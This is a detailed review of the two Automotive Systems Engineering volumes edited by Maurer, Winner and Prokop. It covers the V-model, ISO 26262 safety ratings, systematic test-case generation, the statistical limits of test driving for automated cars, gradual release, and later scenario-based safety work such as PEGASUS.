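# The Automotive Systems Engineering volumes of Markus Maurer and Hermann Winner (2013 and 2018)

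## The two books and the editors' case for systems engineering

*Automotive Systems Engineering* is the title of two collections of research chapters on developing and testing road vehicles whose functions depend on many computers, sensors and engineering disciplines. Springer published the first in 2013, edited by Markus Maurer of the Technische Universität (TU) Braunschweig and Hermann Winner of the TU Darmstadt. The second followed in 2018, with Günther Prokop of the TU Dresden as third editor. Both cover systems engineering, a method for developing complex systems from overall requirements down to parts, with tests planned at each level. Aircraft makers and software developers had long worked this way. Carmakers had begun to, but in the editors' view the people doing it had no shared vocabulary or research community.

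Maurer and Winner (2013) trace *Automotive Systems Engineering* to private conversations about that situation, which led to a workshop between their two institutes. Its eleven chapters consist of an essay by each editor and nine research chapters, most based on doctoral theses that were then unfinished or nearly done. *Automotive Systems Engineering II* (Winner, Prokop and Maurer, 2018) collects eight more chapters from a second and a third workshop, held in March 2013 and September 2014, so some of the work may predate its 2018 publication by several years.

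Most of the chapters concern driver assistance and automated driving. In the first volume they cover system architectures, the merging of sensor data, the safety of an experimental car without mechanical steering or brakes, and the testing of multimedia systems. The second adds a method for generating test cases and an analysis of how an automated car could be validated. Others address energy use. Korzenietz (2013), in *Requirements Analysis for a Universal System Architecture for Ecological and Economical Driver Assistance Systems*, aims to save energy by connecting the power train with the driver-assistance systems, and Lewerenz and Prokop (2018), in *Increasing Energy-Efficient Driving Using Uncertain Online Data of Local Traffic Management Centers*, pursue the same aim with predicted traffic-light states. One chapter covers ride comfort, and another covers how to decide which tests to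 repeat after a design change. Campetelli and Broy (2018), in *Modelling Logical Architecture of Mechatronic Systems and Its Quality Control*, use formal modelling, which describes a system in mathematical terms precise enough to prove that the model has a given property. The editors concede that the second volume reflects the work of only a few institutes.

Winner worked at the supplier Bosch from 1987 to 2001 and headed series development for adaptive cruise control there from 1995, according to TU Darmstadt's biography, *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Hermann Winner*. Maurer headed driver-assistance development at Audi before he moved to Braunschweig in 2007. Prokop worked at Audi and then BMW between 1999 and 2010, according to TU Dresden's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Günther Prokop*.

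### The V-model and ISO 26262

The V-model is a development scheme that descends from requirements to implementation and rises through matching tests. In the version Maurer draws, the left side of the V begins with what users need a vehicle function to do. Engineers turn this into a logical architecture, then a technical one that assigns the work to computers and data buses, then a software architecture and specifications for each software component. At the bottom they write the code. On the way up they test the components, test them again once combined, integrate the whole system, tune it to the vehicle and check the result against the users' requirements. Whoever writes a requirement on the left must also specify the test on the right that shows whether the product meets it. The older waterfall model also put the steps of development in sequence, but Winner credits the V-model as the first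 to tie each step to a stage of testing.

*Design of Ride Comfort Characteristics on Subsystem Level in the Product Development Process* (Angrick, Prokop and Knauer, 2018) applies the same scheme to a whole car. On the left side of the V, developers break targets for the car into targets for subsystems, such as the suspension, and then into properties of components, such as the stiffness of a rubber bushing. About 30 months pass between product planning and the point at which the manufacturer freezes the concept, and about 30 more before production starts. Developers usually have only three or four of those months for each step down the V.

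ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for road vehicles, was first published in 2011 and is based on the V-model. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. To apply the standard, engineers list the ways a function could fail, pair each failure with a driving situation in which it would be dangerous, and rate each pair on three scales.

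| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | light or moderate injuries | severe injuries, survival probable | life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or death | |
| Exposure (E) | very rare situation | under 1% of operating time | 1% to 10% | over 10% |
| Controllability (C) | at least 99% of the people involved can usually avert harm | at least 90% | fewer than 90% | |

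Controllability is how likely the people involved, including the driver and other road users, are to avert harm once a hazardous situation has arisen. The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, a grade from A to D that sets how strict the safety measures must be. Adding the ratings gives the same results as the standard's table: a sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, requires only ordinary quality management. The grade does not depend on how often the part is likely to fail.

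If an emergency brake could activate for no reason on a busy motorway, analysts might rate the hazard S3, E4 and C3, which puts the function under ASIL D. If they can show that nine out of ten drivers behind would cope, controllability improves to C2 and the grade drops to ASIL C, which requires less demanding development work. An estimate of how people react can therefore make a large difference to the cost of development.

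The standard also has a limit that Winner pointed out in 2013. It deals with failures, but a machine perception system can make mistakes without any failure when a situation exceeds its capabilities. For example, a camera that works exactly as designed may still not recognise a pedestrian.

### Winner: the methods exist, the habits do not

Winner (2013), in *Challenges of Automotive Systems Engineering for Industry and Academia*, begins by defining a system as a group of interacting elements with a structure and a boundary. Every element has to be relevant to the system's purpose, "not merely useful". The hard part in practice is setting the boundary. In a transport system, a car is one element. For the carmaker, the system is the car, and for the brake supplier it is the brake module, although adaptive cruise control uses the same brakes for a different purpose. Winner would set the boundary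 to include everything that matters to the purpose and that the developers can influence, with as little complexity as possible.

In his terms, system design produces a particular technical system, and systems engineering is the methodology behind it, which does not depend on any one goal. In industry he mostly sees bottom-up development instead, driven by whatever went wrong last time.

He then gives three ways in which cars differ from aircraft or medical devices. First, the same model has to work in different countries and climates, for drivers of very different skill, and with every engine and option in the catalogue. Second, carmakers improve their vehicles step by step, so a new function has to fit the existing architecture. An add-on nearly always costs less than a fresh start, since the whole expense of a new architecture would fall on the first model to use it. Third, few other products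 are both so critical to safety and sold in such numbers, so a single design error can lead to a vast recall and damage the carmaker's reputation.

Winner reviews the available quality standards, process models, modelling languages, requirements databases and failure analysis techniques, and writes that he knows of no gap that would call for new procedural methods. He sees instead a lack of integration between the methods and a lack of people with the training and practice to use them.

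His explanation is mostly about incentives. Top management introduces the methods through the quality department, and the engineers who have to apply them see extra paperwork and no benefit to themselves. Many, particularly those who write functional software, do not believe they personally could make an error with serious consequences. Managers rarely reward an engineer who quietly prevents a problem as much as one who visibly fixes one. People also like to divide a system into parts they can manage themselves, and if nobody plans the division, some responsibilities overlap and others belong to no one.

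Winner says at the outset that his account does not rest on systematic research, makes no claim to be representative and "may be highly subjective". It is plausible, since he ran series development at a large supplier and has seen how engineers treat a failure analysis imposed on them. But he offers no survey, no count of projects and no comparison of firms that trained their engineers with firms that did not, so the essay cannot show that training and incentives matter more than other causes of bad development.

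The claim that no procedural method is missing is easier to test, because a single counterexample would refute it, and the second volume may contain one. Angrick, Prokop and Knauer report that specialists in handling had good simplified models for the level between whole car and component, while specialists in ride comfort had nothing comparable. The comfort engineers had to go from targets for the car straight to component properties, largely by trial and error. That looks like a missing method. Winner could answer that the procedure, the V, was there and only the engineering content for one of its levels was lacking. His essay leaves room for this answer, because alongside the procedural methods he sees frequent shortcomings in knowing how to get the *right* result: which architecture is best, which criteria to judge it by, how to validate the objectives. Firms settle such questions pragmatically,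 from the current state of the art, and so take on a risk that they mostly cannot see. This seems a large concession. It means that the thesis that methods are not lacking covers the management of development but leaves open much of the engineering, which the research chapters in both volumes mostly deal with.

Winner regards systems engineering as a framework for research on systems and does not want it to become a research discipline alongside mechanical engineering or control theory. The framework ties a project to an overall goal and makes its results checkable. Academics have time for fundamental reviews, while industry does not, and they can develop criteria for judging a product without being responsible for building it. He considers the rising side of the V, which covers testing, especially well suited to academics.

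Winner argues that automotive systems engineering is not a discipline because it has no scientific community and no consistent research language. This is a little odd in a book whose stated aim, in the preface, is to build such a community and standardise its terms. In the next chapter, Maurer reports that his group is developing a theory of automotive systems engineering and teaching it in its own lecture series. The two editors agree on what the work should look like but seem to agree less on what it might become.

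### Maurer: the perspective that carmakers lacked

Winner looks at why engineers neglect methods they already have, while Maurer (2013), in *Automotive Systems Engineering: A Personal Perspective*, looks at the jobs those engineers hold. German carmakers traditionally had two kinds of developer. Design engineers drew components, and application engineers tested them in the vehicle. Both thought in terms of components. At Audi, the application engineer's job had grown into that of the "property engineer", who is responsible for something the customer notices, such as braking distance. The wheel brakes, axles, tyres and several electronic control systems all contribute to that distance.

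Maurer wants to add a third perspective to those of the component and the customer, one that treats the vehicle as a system and describes its properties quantitatively. It does not matter to him whether this creates a new job title. He expects gains in objective evaluation, functional safety and the mastery of complexity.

Maurer bases his case for objective evaluation on the choice of sensors for the Audi A8 of model year 2010. The developers tested several kinds of forward-looking radar, laser and video sensors, almost every kind from more than one supplier. There was no established measure of quality and no reference sensor for comparison, so the team relied on in-house criteria and expert judgement. Maurer would rather derive the requirements for a sensor from the assistance functions planned for the future, and then measure whether the sensor meets them. His institute was building a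 test vehicle for this purpose.

On complexity, Maurer puts most weight on the functional system architecture, a description of a system's tasks and the information passed between them, independent of hardware. He argues that such descriptions last. Since carmakers keep theirs confidential, he shows the one from his 1990s doctoral thesis and finds that newer architectures have only added to it, while new data buses transformed the hardware. The example is nice but hardly neutral, because Maurer is judging his own design, and the two newer architectures he compares it with come from Winner's institute and appear in the same book. He also argues for an explicit self-representation, a vehicle's internal record of its own condition and capabilities, in place of diagnostic knowledge scattered over many control units.

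Maurer says that his group had not planned to study functional safety, but that work with experimental vehicles changed their minds. When the group's automated car drove on Braunschweig's inner ring road, it still relied on a safety driver with a second operator as its safe state.

His evidence is broader than Winner's, but he describes it in no more detail. He draws on two decades of experience, joint projects and interviews with colleagues at seven companies, including BMW, Bosch and Toyota. He concludes that delivering complex, safety-critical vehicle systems on time, to standard and within budget remained a major challenge. He does not say how many people he interviewed or what he asked them. The interviews make it likely that the problem extended beyond Audi, but he offers only examples to support his separate claim that a systems view would solve it.

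### The emergency-braking loop

The most practical part of Maurer's essay is a design procedure from an Audi research project on automatic emergency braking, which he and K.-F. Wörsdörfer had presented in 2002. The diagram is a circle with a shortcut. Work starts from something the driver needs, and the team derives a possible assistance function from it. Experts from different departments then go through the proposal:

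- Is it feasible with current technology?
- Can untrained users control its gaps and failures in every situation?
- Will they understand what the function does and where it stops?
- Is there a sensible way for driver and system to communicate?
- Can customers afford it, and does it suit the brand?

If the answers conflict, the team takes the shortcut back to the beginning before it has gone halfway round the circle. This inner loop requires experts' time and perhaps some simulation. It normally involves no prototype, although a basic question may occasionally need an experiment. The team builds a prototype and goes round the rest of the circle, through to validation, only when the experts agree on a definition that resolves every conflict they have found.

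Maurer gives a complete worked example of the loop in his 2012 chapter *Forward Collision Warning and Avoidance*, but his discussion of the emergency brake in the essay shows the kind of conflict the experts have to find. A brake that triggers early prevents more crashes, but it also brakes for drivers who were about to steer round the obstacle. The developers decided that the system would act only once the driver could no longer avoid the accident within the limits of the car's handling. This made false alarms much less of a problem, but it also changed the product from a system that prevents collisions to one that makes them less severe.

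It also made the product hard to test. The brake should fire only when a crash is already unavoidable, so every correct firing in a real test ends in a crash. Conventional driving simulators could not combine such hard braking with a natural view of the road. The solution was a vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, in which a test driver steers a real car on a real track and sees simulated traffic through transparent glasses. A group of experts can work out in an afternoon's discussion that a late trigger rules out ordinary test drives, which spares the team from discovering it after paying for a prototype.

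Maurer calls the introduction of the V-model an important milestone and credits it with making development much more structured. But he objects, citing earlier textbooks, that a strict descent from requirements presupposes that developers know the requirements, which they do not at the start of an innovative project. In reality they repeat steps of the V or go through all of it several times. He adds that the more detail engineers put into the requirements of a complex assistance system, the clearer it becomes how little of its behaviour their tests cover. The loop deals with the first problem by giving the team a low-effort way to find out what to require, but it does little for test coverage. The team may also have to repeat the loop after the prototype stage. If production sensors arrive shortly before launch and fall short of their specifications, the team has to trim the function to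 fit them.

In the ride-comfort chapter, Angrick, Prokop and Knauer address the same shortage of early knowledge differently. They keep the V-model but use coarser models in its upper levels. These treat an axle as a black box with a few measurable characteristics, so engineers can calculate before anyone has chosen the type of axle. This works where the physics is well understood and only the components are undecided. It is less clear what a coarse model would represent for a function that no car has yet had, and Maurer's round of experts seems a better start there.

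The essay gives no figures for prototypes avoided or months saved, and it does not compare projects that used the loop with projects that did not. Work on such procedures has nevertheless continued. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025) extends a process model for systematic design to automated driving, building on contributions from Andreas Reschka and Gerrit Bagschik, who also wrote for the 2018 volume. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), by researchers with posts at Ulm and Erlangen-Nuremberg, also extends the V-model, in this case to include AI components.

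### Drawing team boundaries where the interfaces are simple

Maurer applies the same thinking to the company. Driver assistance at the carmakers had developed around the actuators, the parts that carry out an action. Brake developers noticed that a radar would let their brakes respond to an obstacle, and headlight developers noticed that information about the surroundings would let their lamps turn. Each group built its own assistance systems. Soon several teams had sensors covering much the same stretch of road, and companies set up central teams to handle perception for the whole vehicle.

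Maurer thinks that this reform stopped too early. He describes a driver-assistance system as a chain of sensors, assistance functions and actuators. The connection between functions and actuators is easy to specify, but the one between perception and functions is much more complicated and less well understood, and he expects engineers to keep changing it for decades. He therefore wants organisational boundaries to run where the interface is simple, between the people who develop assistance functions and the people who develop brakes, steering or lights. A company that centralises perception but leaves the functions scattered among the actuator departments has put its boundary in the worst place, because departments then have to negotiate changes to the interface that changes most.

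The argument is good and simple, but it is deduced from a three-box diagram, without evidence from a company that reorganised in this way and recorded what happened. It also depends on the actuator side staying simple, which Maurer's essay gives some reason to doubt. He reports that developers of hybrid drive trains, which are on that side of the diagram, had recently begun to describe the same problems as their colleagues in driver assistance.

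## Choosing test cases and the limits of test driving

Maurer complains that tests cover little of what a complex assistance system can do. This is because the features of a driving situation can combine in so many ways. Five features with six possible values each give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and every further feature multiplies that number. In *A Method for an Efficient, Systematic Test Case Generation*, Schuldt, Reschka and Maurer (2018) describe how to pick a small share of the combinations and still know what that share covers. They use simulation to test only the driving function, the software that decides how to steer and brake. The simulator gives it the positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles directly. They leave out the perception software because they doubt that anyone can simulate raw sensor data realistically enough.

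### Building a scenario in four levels

A scenario describes a sequence of traffic events, including the road, participants and conditions. Schuldt and colleagues build it in four levels. The lowest is the road network, which consists of straights, curves and the transitions between them, with their lanes, markings and surface. Engineers take the permitted values from road-building guidelines, which require a curve radius of at least 900 metres for a long-distance German Autobahn. The second level adapts the road to a special situation, mainly through temporary changes such as road works. The old lane markings stay visible there, so the system has to cope with contradictory lines. The third level adds moving elements, mainly other vehicles, and the fourth adds the environment, meaning time of day and weather. Engineers can change one level and keep the others, so the same road works can reappear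 on a bend or in snow.

The moving elements are hard to repeat. Suppose another car is scripted to pull out after ten seconds. If a human driving the test car approaches more slowly than last time, the other car pulls out too far ahead and the test has changed. The authors therefore give each manoeuvre a start condition, such as a certain distance to the test car, and a scheduler adapts the other vehicles' behaviour so that the scene stays the same as seen from the test car.

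### From 81 combinations to nine tests

Many features are continuous. The gap between two traffic cones, for example, can be any length, so engineers first divide the range into equivalence classes, within which they expect the system to behave alike. For cones, the chapter suggests gaps of 0.7 to 3 metres, 3 to 10 metres and 10 to 20 metres. If the system does behave alike within each class, one test per class is enough. Boundary value analysis then takes the test value from the edge of a class, where a fault is more likely to show. Some classes should lie outside the specification, because road workers do not always follow the guidelines. The division into classes is the weak point, because a fault that occurs only between two tested values goes unnoticed. The chapter describes the right choice of steps as an open research question.

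To reduce the combinations, they borrow from software testing, where many faults appear only when two particular values meet. Pairwise coverage means that every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. Take one feature from each scenario level, with three values each. That gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine tests contain every pair:

| Test | Road | Road works | Traffic | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
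| 1 | straight | none | none | dry |
| 2 | straight | cones | car ahead | rain |
| 3 | straight | barriers | car changing lane | snow |
| 4 | gentle curve | none | car ahead | snow |
| 5 | gentle curve | cones | car changing lane | dry |
| 6 | gentle curve | barriers | none | rain |
| 7 | sharp curve | none | car changing lane | rain |
| 8 | sharp curve | cones | none | snow |
| 9 | sharp curve | barriers | car ahead | dry |

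The nine tests combine each road type with each kind of weather, each kind of road works with each kind of traffic, and so on. But they include a sharp curve with cones only in snow, so they miss a failure that occurs there in rain. They cover 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 108 would take 27 tests.

The chapter's case study is the constriction assist, a function that helps drivers steer through narrow stretches of urban road. In the test scenario, road works shift the lane sideways. The authors vary five features:

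- the size of the shift (four values from 3.5 to 14 metres)
- the ratio of the shift to the length over which it happens (six values from 1:5 to 1:25)
- the type of barrier (beacons, cones or concrete)
- the spacing of the barriers (five values from 5 to 13 metres)
- the lane width (six values from 2.5 to 3.75 metres)

Together these give 4 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 2,160 combinations. The IPOG algorithm, which adds one feature at a time and extends the existing tests to cover the new pairs of values, needs only 36 tests. No smaller set could cover every pair, because the six ratios and six lane widths alone form 36 pairs and each test can include only one of them. The printed list covers every pair, but it omits a case that an engineer might well worry about, a 2.5-metre lane that shifts at 1:5 between concrete barriers. That width and ratio occur together in only one test, which uses traffic beacons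 as the barriers.

The case study ends with the list. The authors do not report running the tests or finding any faults, so the study establishes a 98% saving in effort but not how many faults the 36 tests would catch. Only the test car moves in the scenario, so the study does not try out the third level. The authors also concede that a method based on guidelines misses whatever the guidelines do not describe.

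When a design changes after testing, engineers cannot afford to repeat every test. *Methods for Change Management in Automotive Release Processes* (Singer, 2018) compares two ways of choosing which tests to repeat. Engineers can start with an empty list and add the tests that the change seems to require, or start with the full list and remove tests they can show to be unnecessary. Singer develops the second approach. Engineers may remove a test if they have formal evidence that the change cannot affect its result, for example because the altered function can never activate in that manoeuvre. They may also remove it if one or more remaining tests would show the effect of the change at least as well, but they must then keep those tests. Singer is cautious about removing tests because an unnecessary vehicle test wastes roughly €1,000 to €10,000, while a missed fault can lead to a recall costing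 €1 million to €100 million. The method depends on the quality of the original list, and Singer leaves open how engineers would produce the formal evidence in practice.

### Why test driving cannot prove safety before release

In *Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving*, Winner, Wachenfeld and Junietz (2018) explain why test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe when no human supervises it. They compare such a car with human drivers on the same kind of road. German Autobahns had 1.9 deaths per billion vehicle kilometres in 2013, against 4.6 on all German roads.

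Call the average distance between two fatal accidents in present traffic the reference distance. If accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* accidents is λᵏe^(−λ)/*k*!, where λ is the expected number. A car exactly as safe as present traffic, driven for three reference distances, has λ = 3 and gets through without an accident with probability e⁻³, or 5%. An accident-free test of that length therefore gives 95% confidence that the car is safer than present traffic. But a car twice as safe has λ = 1.5 and passes only 22% of the time, so the test would reject most good cars. A longer test that tolerates some accidents separates the two better:

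| Test distance | Accidents allowed | A car as safe as present traffic passes | A car twice as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reference distances | 0 | 5% | 22% |
| 10 reference distances | 4 | 3% | 44% |
| 20 reference distances | 12 | 4% | 79% |

This is why the chapter calls for up to 20 reference distances. *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving* (Wachenfeld, 2017) accepts a 50% chance of passing and arrives at about ten. At 1.9 deaths per billion kilometres, one death occurs about every 530 million kilometres, so 20 reference distances come to about 10 billion kilometres. If each car drives 5,000 Autobahn kilometres a year, the test would occupy two million cars for a year. The calculation treats each death as a separate accident and assumes a constant number of deaths per accident. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reached a similar conclusion for the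 United States, putting the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

Even these distances depend on favourable assumptions. The routes have to be representative, since ten billion kilometres in good weather would provide little evidence about driving in fog. The accidents have to be independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running identical software, because one fault can cause the same crash many times. The car also has to stay the same throughout. Wachenfeld notes that a change to the system would mean driving the whole distance again. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps weekly, and every change in the surroundings potentially invalidates earlier experience. Koopman adds that the human accident rate is difficult to determine.

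Carmakers could release earlier assistance systems after far less test driving because those systems relied on a human driver. When a test driver coped with a system in a sample of situations, engineers could assume that other licensed drivers would cope in similar ones. Wachenfeld observes that a licence implies much that nobody examines, such as years of experience as a road user and ordinary social behaviour. He knows of no valid method for testing the same abilities in a machine.

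### Critical scenarios and "dark matter"

If accidents are too rare to count, engineers can look at what comes before them. Winner and colleagues define a critical scenario as a stretch of driving in which a chosen measure of danger passes a threshold, whether or not an accident follows. The number of accidents is the number of critical scenarios multiplied by the probability that each becomes an accident. The driver's behaviour and the surrounding traffic determine how many critical scenarios arise, and the skill of the driver and other road users determines how many of them become accidents.

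Police records contain accidents but hardly any near misses. Aviation and health care have systems for reporting such incidents, but road traffic does not, and the authors call these unrecorded incidents "dark matter". If researchers knew these scenarios, they could test an automated car in them and compare it with human drivers long before enough fatal accidents had occurred.

An automated car would not simply inherit the human driver's scenarios. It may tailgate less, but it perceives the road differently and other people may behave differently around it, so new kinds of critical scenario arise. The chapter's equations for this step appear to contain misprints. One has the human driver's accidents on the left and a sum of critical scenarios, where accidents belong, on the right. The evident intended form is:

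accidents of automated cars = (old-type scenarios × their accident probability) + (new-type scenarios × their accident probability)

An example with invented numbers shows why the second term matters. Suppose that over a given distance, human drivers meet 1,000 critical scenarios and 1% of these become accidents, so they have 10 accidents. Automated cars meet 400 scenarios of the old type, of which 1% become accidents, and 200 of a new type, of which 5% do. They have 4 + 10 = 14 accidents, although they meet far fewer critical scenarios. Removing human error is therefore not enough to show that a car is safer.

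The authors admit that a single probability for all scenarios is too simple, and that it should vary with the danger reached and the severity of the accident. The larger gap is the lack of a valid measure of danger. Without one, nobody can tell which scenarios are critical, and the model is still only a plan for collecting data.

### Test tools and the models behind them

Winner and colleagues classify test tools by whether the vehicle and its surroundings are real, artificial or virtual. "Artificial" covers staged arrangements, such as a test track where the other drivers know they are taking part in a test. Of the nine possible combinations, they rule out the two that join a fully real side to a fully virtual one, since a real radar cannot sense a virtual road. The main tools differ in what they give up:

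| Tool | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real car in public traffic | nothing simplified | risk of accidents, situations left to chance, possible only late in development |
| Real car on a test track | safer, repeatable situations | staging takes time and money |
| Automated car in public traffic with a supervisor | someone can intervene | further from the car's eventual use |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop, with real components and simulated traffic | safe and easy to vary | results depend on the models |
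| Software-in-the-loop, with everything simulated | many tests in parallel, before a car exists | every model needs validation |

Models of vehicle dynamics are already good enough for use in approving stability control, but models of the sensors that perceive the surroundings are not yet good enough for approvals. A 77-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, so an exact simulation would have to divide every surface into pieces of that size, or 62,500 per square metre. It would also need the orientation and reflectivity of each piece at every time step, and the 2018 chapter describes this as impossible. Simpler models might be enough, but there was no agreed measure of when one is valid. Mathematical proofs also depend on a valid model. The chapter quotes a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a robot never collides, "as long as the robot system fits to the model".

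The catalogue of tests also needs checking. One proposal is to count surprises per distance driven. A surprise is an unwanted condition that the specification excludes or fails to mention, whether or not it is dangerous. Engineers add each one to the catalogue, and surprises should become rarer as the catalogue matures. The rate of surprises is a useful measure of progress but a weaker measure of safety. Common surprises turn up first, so the rate can fall steeply while rare and deadly ones remain. It will also fall if the cars keep to familiar roads.

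Wachenfeld and Winner developed VAAFO (Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation) to find surprises without endangering anyone. While a human or an older system drives, the new function drives a simulated copy of the car in the background. The simulation restarts constantly and compares its results with the real drive. If they differ significantly, the car saves the most recent data from a temporary memory. VAAFO can thus collect cases from ordinary customers' journeys without storing every kilometre. However, the other road users respond to the real car, not the simulated one. If only the simulated car brakes, the reaction of the driver behind has to be guessed, and they consider existing models of other road users inadequate.

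### Gradual release

Since the proof needs more kilometres than any test programme can supply, Winner and colleagues propose collecting them after release. A manufacturer would first make the driving task easier, by lowering speeds or keeping to a few well-tested roads, and put a limited number of cars into use. The predicted added risk would have to stay below the yearly fluctuations in accident statistics. Wachenfeld worked out the strategy in detail, with a cap on use that changes as evidence accumulates.

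A simplified example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a car has driven 30 million kilometres without a fatal accident. With 95% confidence, its fatal accident rate is at most one per 10 million kilometres. If society accepts an expected five fatal accidents in the next year, the fleet may drive 50 million kilometres, which is 10,000 cars at 5,000 kilometres each. If one fatal accident occurs that year, the total is one in 80 million kilometres, the 95% upper limit on the rate falls to one per 17 million, and the cap can rise to about 17,000 cars.

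The cap limits the total harm but does little to protect the people in the cars. In the example, the worst plausible rate at the start is about fifty times the Autobahn average. Wachenfeld therefore separates two requirements: society needs a limit on the number of accidents, and users need an objective estimate of the lowest level of safety they might face.

People outside the car get no such choice. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who finds it odd that tests on public roads continue after deaths and injuries that would surely have halted a drug trial. But drug trials also begin with few people and expand as evidence comes in, roughly as gradual release would. RAND likewise recommends rules that evolve with the technology because uncertainty will persist. If all use were refused before proof of safety, that proof would never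 arrive, even for a car that would save lives. Still, pedestrians near an automated car have not consented to the risk, as participants in a drug trial have.

The condition does not answer this objection, and it allows more deaths than it appears to. Germany had 3,339 road deaths in 2013. Chance alone would move that total by about 58 in a typical year, so a programme could add dozens of deaths and stay within the fluctuations. Those deaths would be hard to detect in the national figures, but they could all occur in the one city where the cars drive. A fixed limit on deaths, announced in advance and checked against the fleet's own record, would be easier to defend. Wachenfeld leaves open how much harm from such a machine is acceptable to the people exposed to it.

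## Later safety-assurance work, 2018 to 2026

If test driving cannot prove a car safe before release, someone has to choose specific situations to test it in. The 2018 volume mentioned PEGASUS, a German research project that was already working on this. The project ran from January 2016 to June 2019, with 17 partners from industry and research.

### What PEGASUS delivered

The partners worked on one example, a motorway chauffeur that drives at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes by itself while the driver does something else. In *PEGASUS*, their final report on Bosch's part of the work, Speh, Brade and colleagues give the project's two main questions as how good an automated vehicle has to be and how to show that it is that good.

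The partners answered the second question with a chain of tools, which they demonstrated near Wolfsburg in May 2019. Pfeffer (2019) describes the chain in *Manufacturers present Results on Automated Driving*. Traffic situations from field tests, driving simulators and accident records go into a common database. Most tests then run in simulation, and drives on a test site check the simulated results. A final safety evaluation produces a recommendation on release. The first question remained open, and Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, still found no concise definition of how much risk is too much for an automated car.

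PEGASUS also made some progress on sensor models, which the 2018 volume had described as not good enough for approvals. Bosch built radar and camera models that reproduce typical effects, such as a limited field of view, hidden objects and noise in the radar signal, as well as a simple physical model of a radar. Speh and colleagues sort the limits of scenario-based testing into "assumption coverage", "unfounded evidence" and "unused evidence". Passing every test in a catalogue does not show that the catalogue's assumptions about traffic were right.

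### From four levels to six layers

The project's way of describing scenarios descends from the four levels of Schuldt and colleagues. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2018), in *Ontology Based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, split the lowest level in two, and PEGASUS added a sixth layer for digital information. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) lists the result:

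| Schuldt's four levels | The six PEGASUS layers |
|---|---|
| Road network | 1. Road geometry |
| | 2. Traffic infrastructure |
| Adaptation to special situations | 3. Temporary changes, such as road works |
| Moving elements | 4. Vehicles, pedestrians and other movable objects |
| Environment | 5. Weather and other environmental influences |
| | 6. Digital maps and radio messages to and from vehicles |

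With the sixth layer, engineers can vary a fault that a camera would never see, such as an outdated map.

The Braunschweig group also separated three degrees of detail for scenarios, which *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) defines. A functional scenario is a description in words: a car passes road works where the lane shifts sideways. A logical scenario gives the parameters and their ranges, for example a lane 2.5 to 3.75 metres wide and a shift of 3.5 to 14 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value so it can be run. Logical scenarios can include probability distributions, which pairwise coverage lacks. In Schuldt's list of 36 tests, a lane width that drivers meet daily counts as much as one they meet once in ten years. This equal weighting is reasonable for finding faults but gives no estimate of risk.

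PEGASUS covered only motorways. Its successor, VVM (2019 to 2023), extended the approach to cities, where many more scenarios are possible. In *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, Nolte and Maurer (2025) still use the six layers, in a version that Scholtes and colleagues adapted to urban traffic in 2021. A shared urban database has been harder to build. According to *scenario.center* (2024), existing databases either lacked urban scenarios or could not place all scenarios of one type in a common parameter space.

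ISO 34502, the international framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, appeared in 2022. It groups scenarios by whether they disturb perception, traffic or vehicle control. That scheme came from Japanese carmakers, so the standard seems to have developed alongside the two volumes more than from them.

### The design loop after ISO 26262

Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, including Maurer, adapted Maurer's design loop to ISO 26262 in *Systematic Design of Automated Driving Functions Considering Functional Safety Aspects* (2017). They trace the loop to Maurer's 2002 talk with Wörsdörfer and do not cite the 2013 book.

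The main change is that engineers write the safety concept sooner. In earlier versions it came late in the outer circle. In the new version they collect use cases, write an "item definition" describing the function and its surroundings, analyse the hazards and set safety goals, each with an ASIL. They then write a functional safety concept, which describes what the system must do to meet those goals without naming any hardware. Once this concept is written, they check whether users will understand the function and whether anyone will buy it. The technical safety concept, which assigns the work to hardware and software, follows during system design.

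There are now two ways to return to an earlier step. "Item refinement" changes what the function is supposed to do, usually by narrowing it. "Safety refinement" completes the list of malfunctions and hazards without changing the function.

*Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, by Graubohm and Maurer, first appeared as a chapter in a 2024 handbook and went online in August 2025. They recommend that developers give up or narrow any function for which no workable safety concept is in sight, before spending money on a prototype. They also ask developers to disclose the remaining risks during design, so that the public can debate them.

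The chapter's example is aFAS, an unmanned vehicle that follows road workers along the hard shoulder of a motorway and shields them from traffic. The team originally wanted the vehicle to move into the right-hand lane to get round a stationary obstacle. The hazard analysis showed that this would be dangerous in moving traffic. It would also have ruled out the simplest safety rule available, that the vehicle must never cross the line beside the shoulder. The team dropped the manoeuvre, rewrote the item definition and finished the analysis with 17 safety goals. It tested the vehicle on a closed track, then on a new motorway not yet open to traffic, and finally in live traffic. At the public demonstration in 2018, nobody sat in the vehicle, but a person in the vehicle ahead could stop it by radio.

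This is better evidence for the loop than Maurer could offer in 2013, because it records a specific conflict that the team resolved on paper. However, the evidence comes from one project, described by people who worked on the method, and because it was a research project, it hardly tested the market step.

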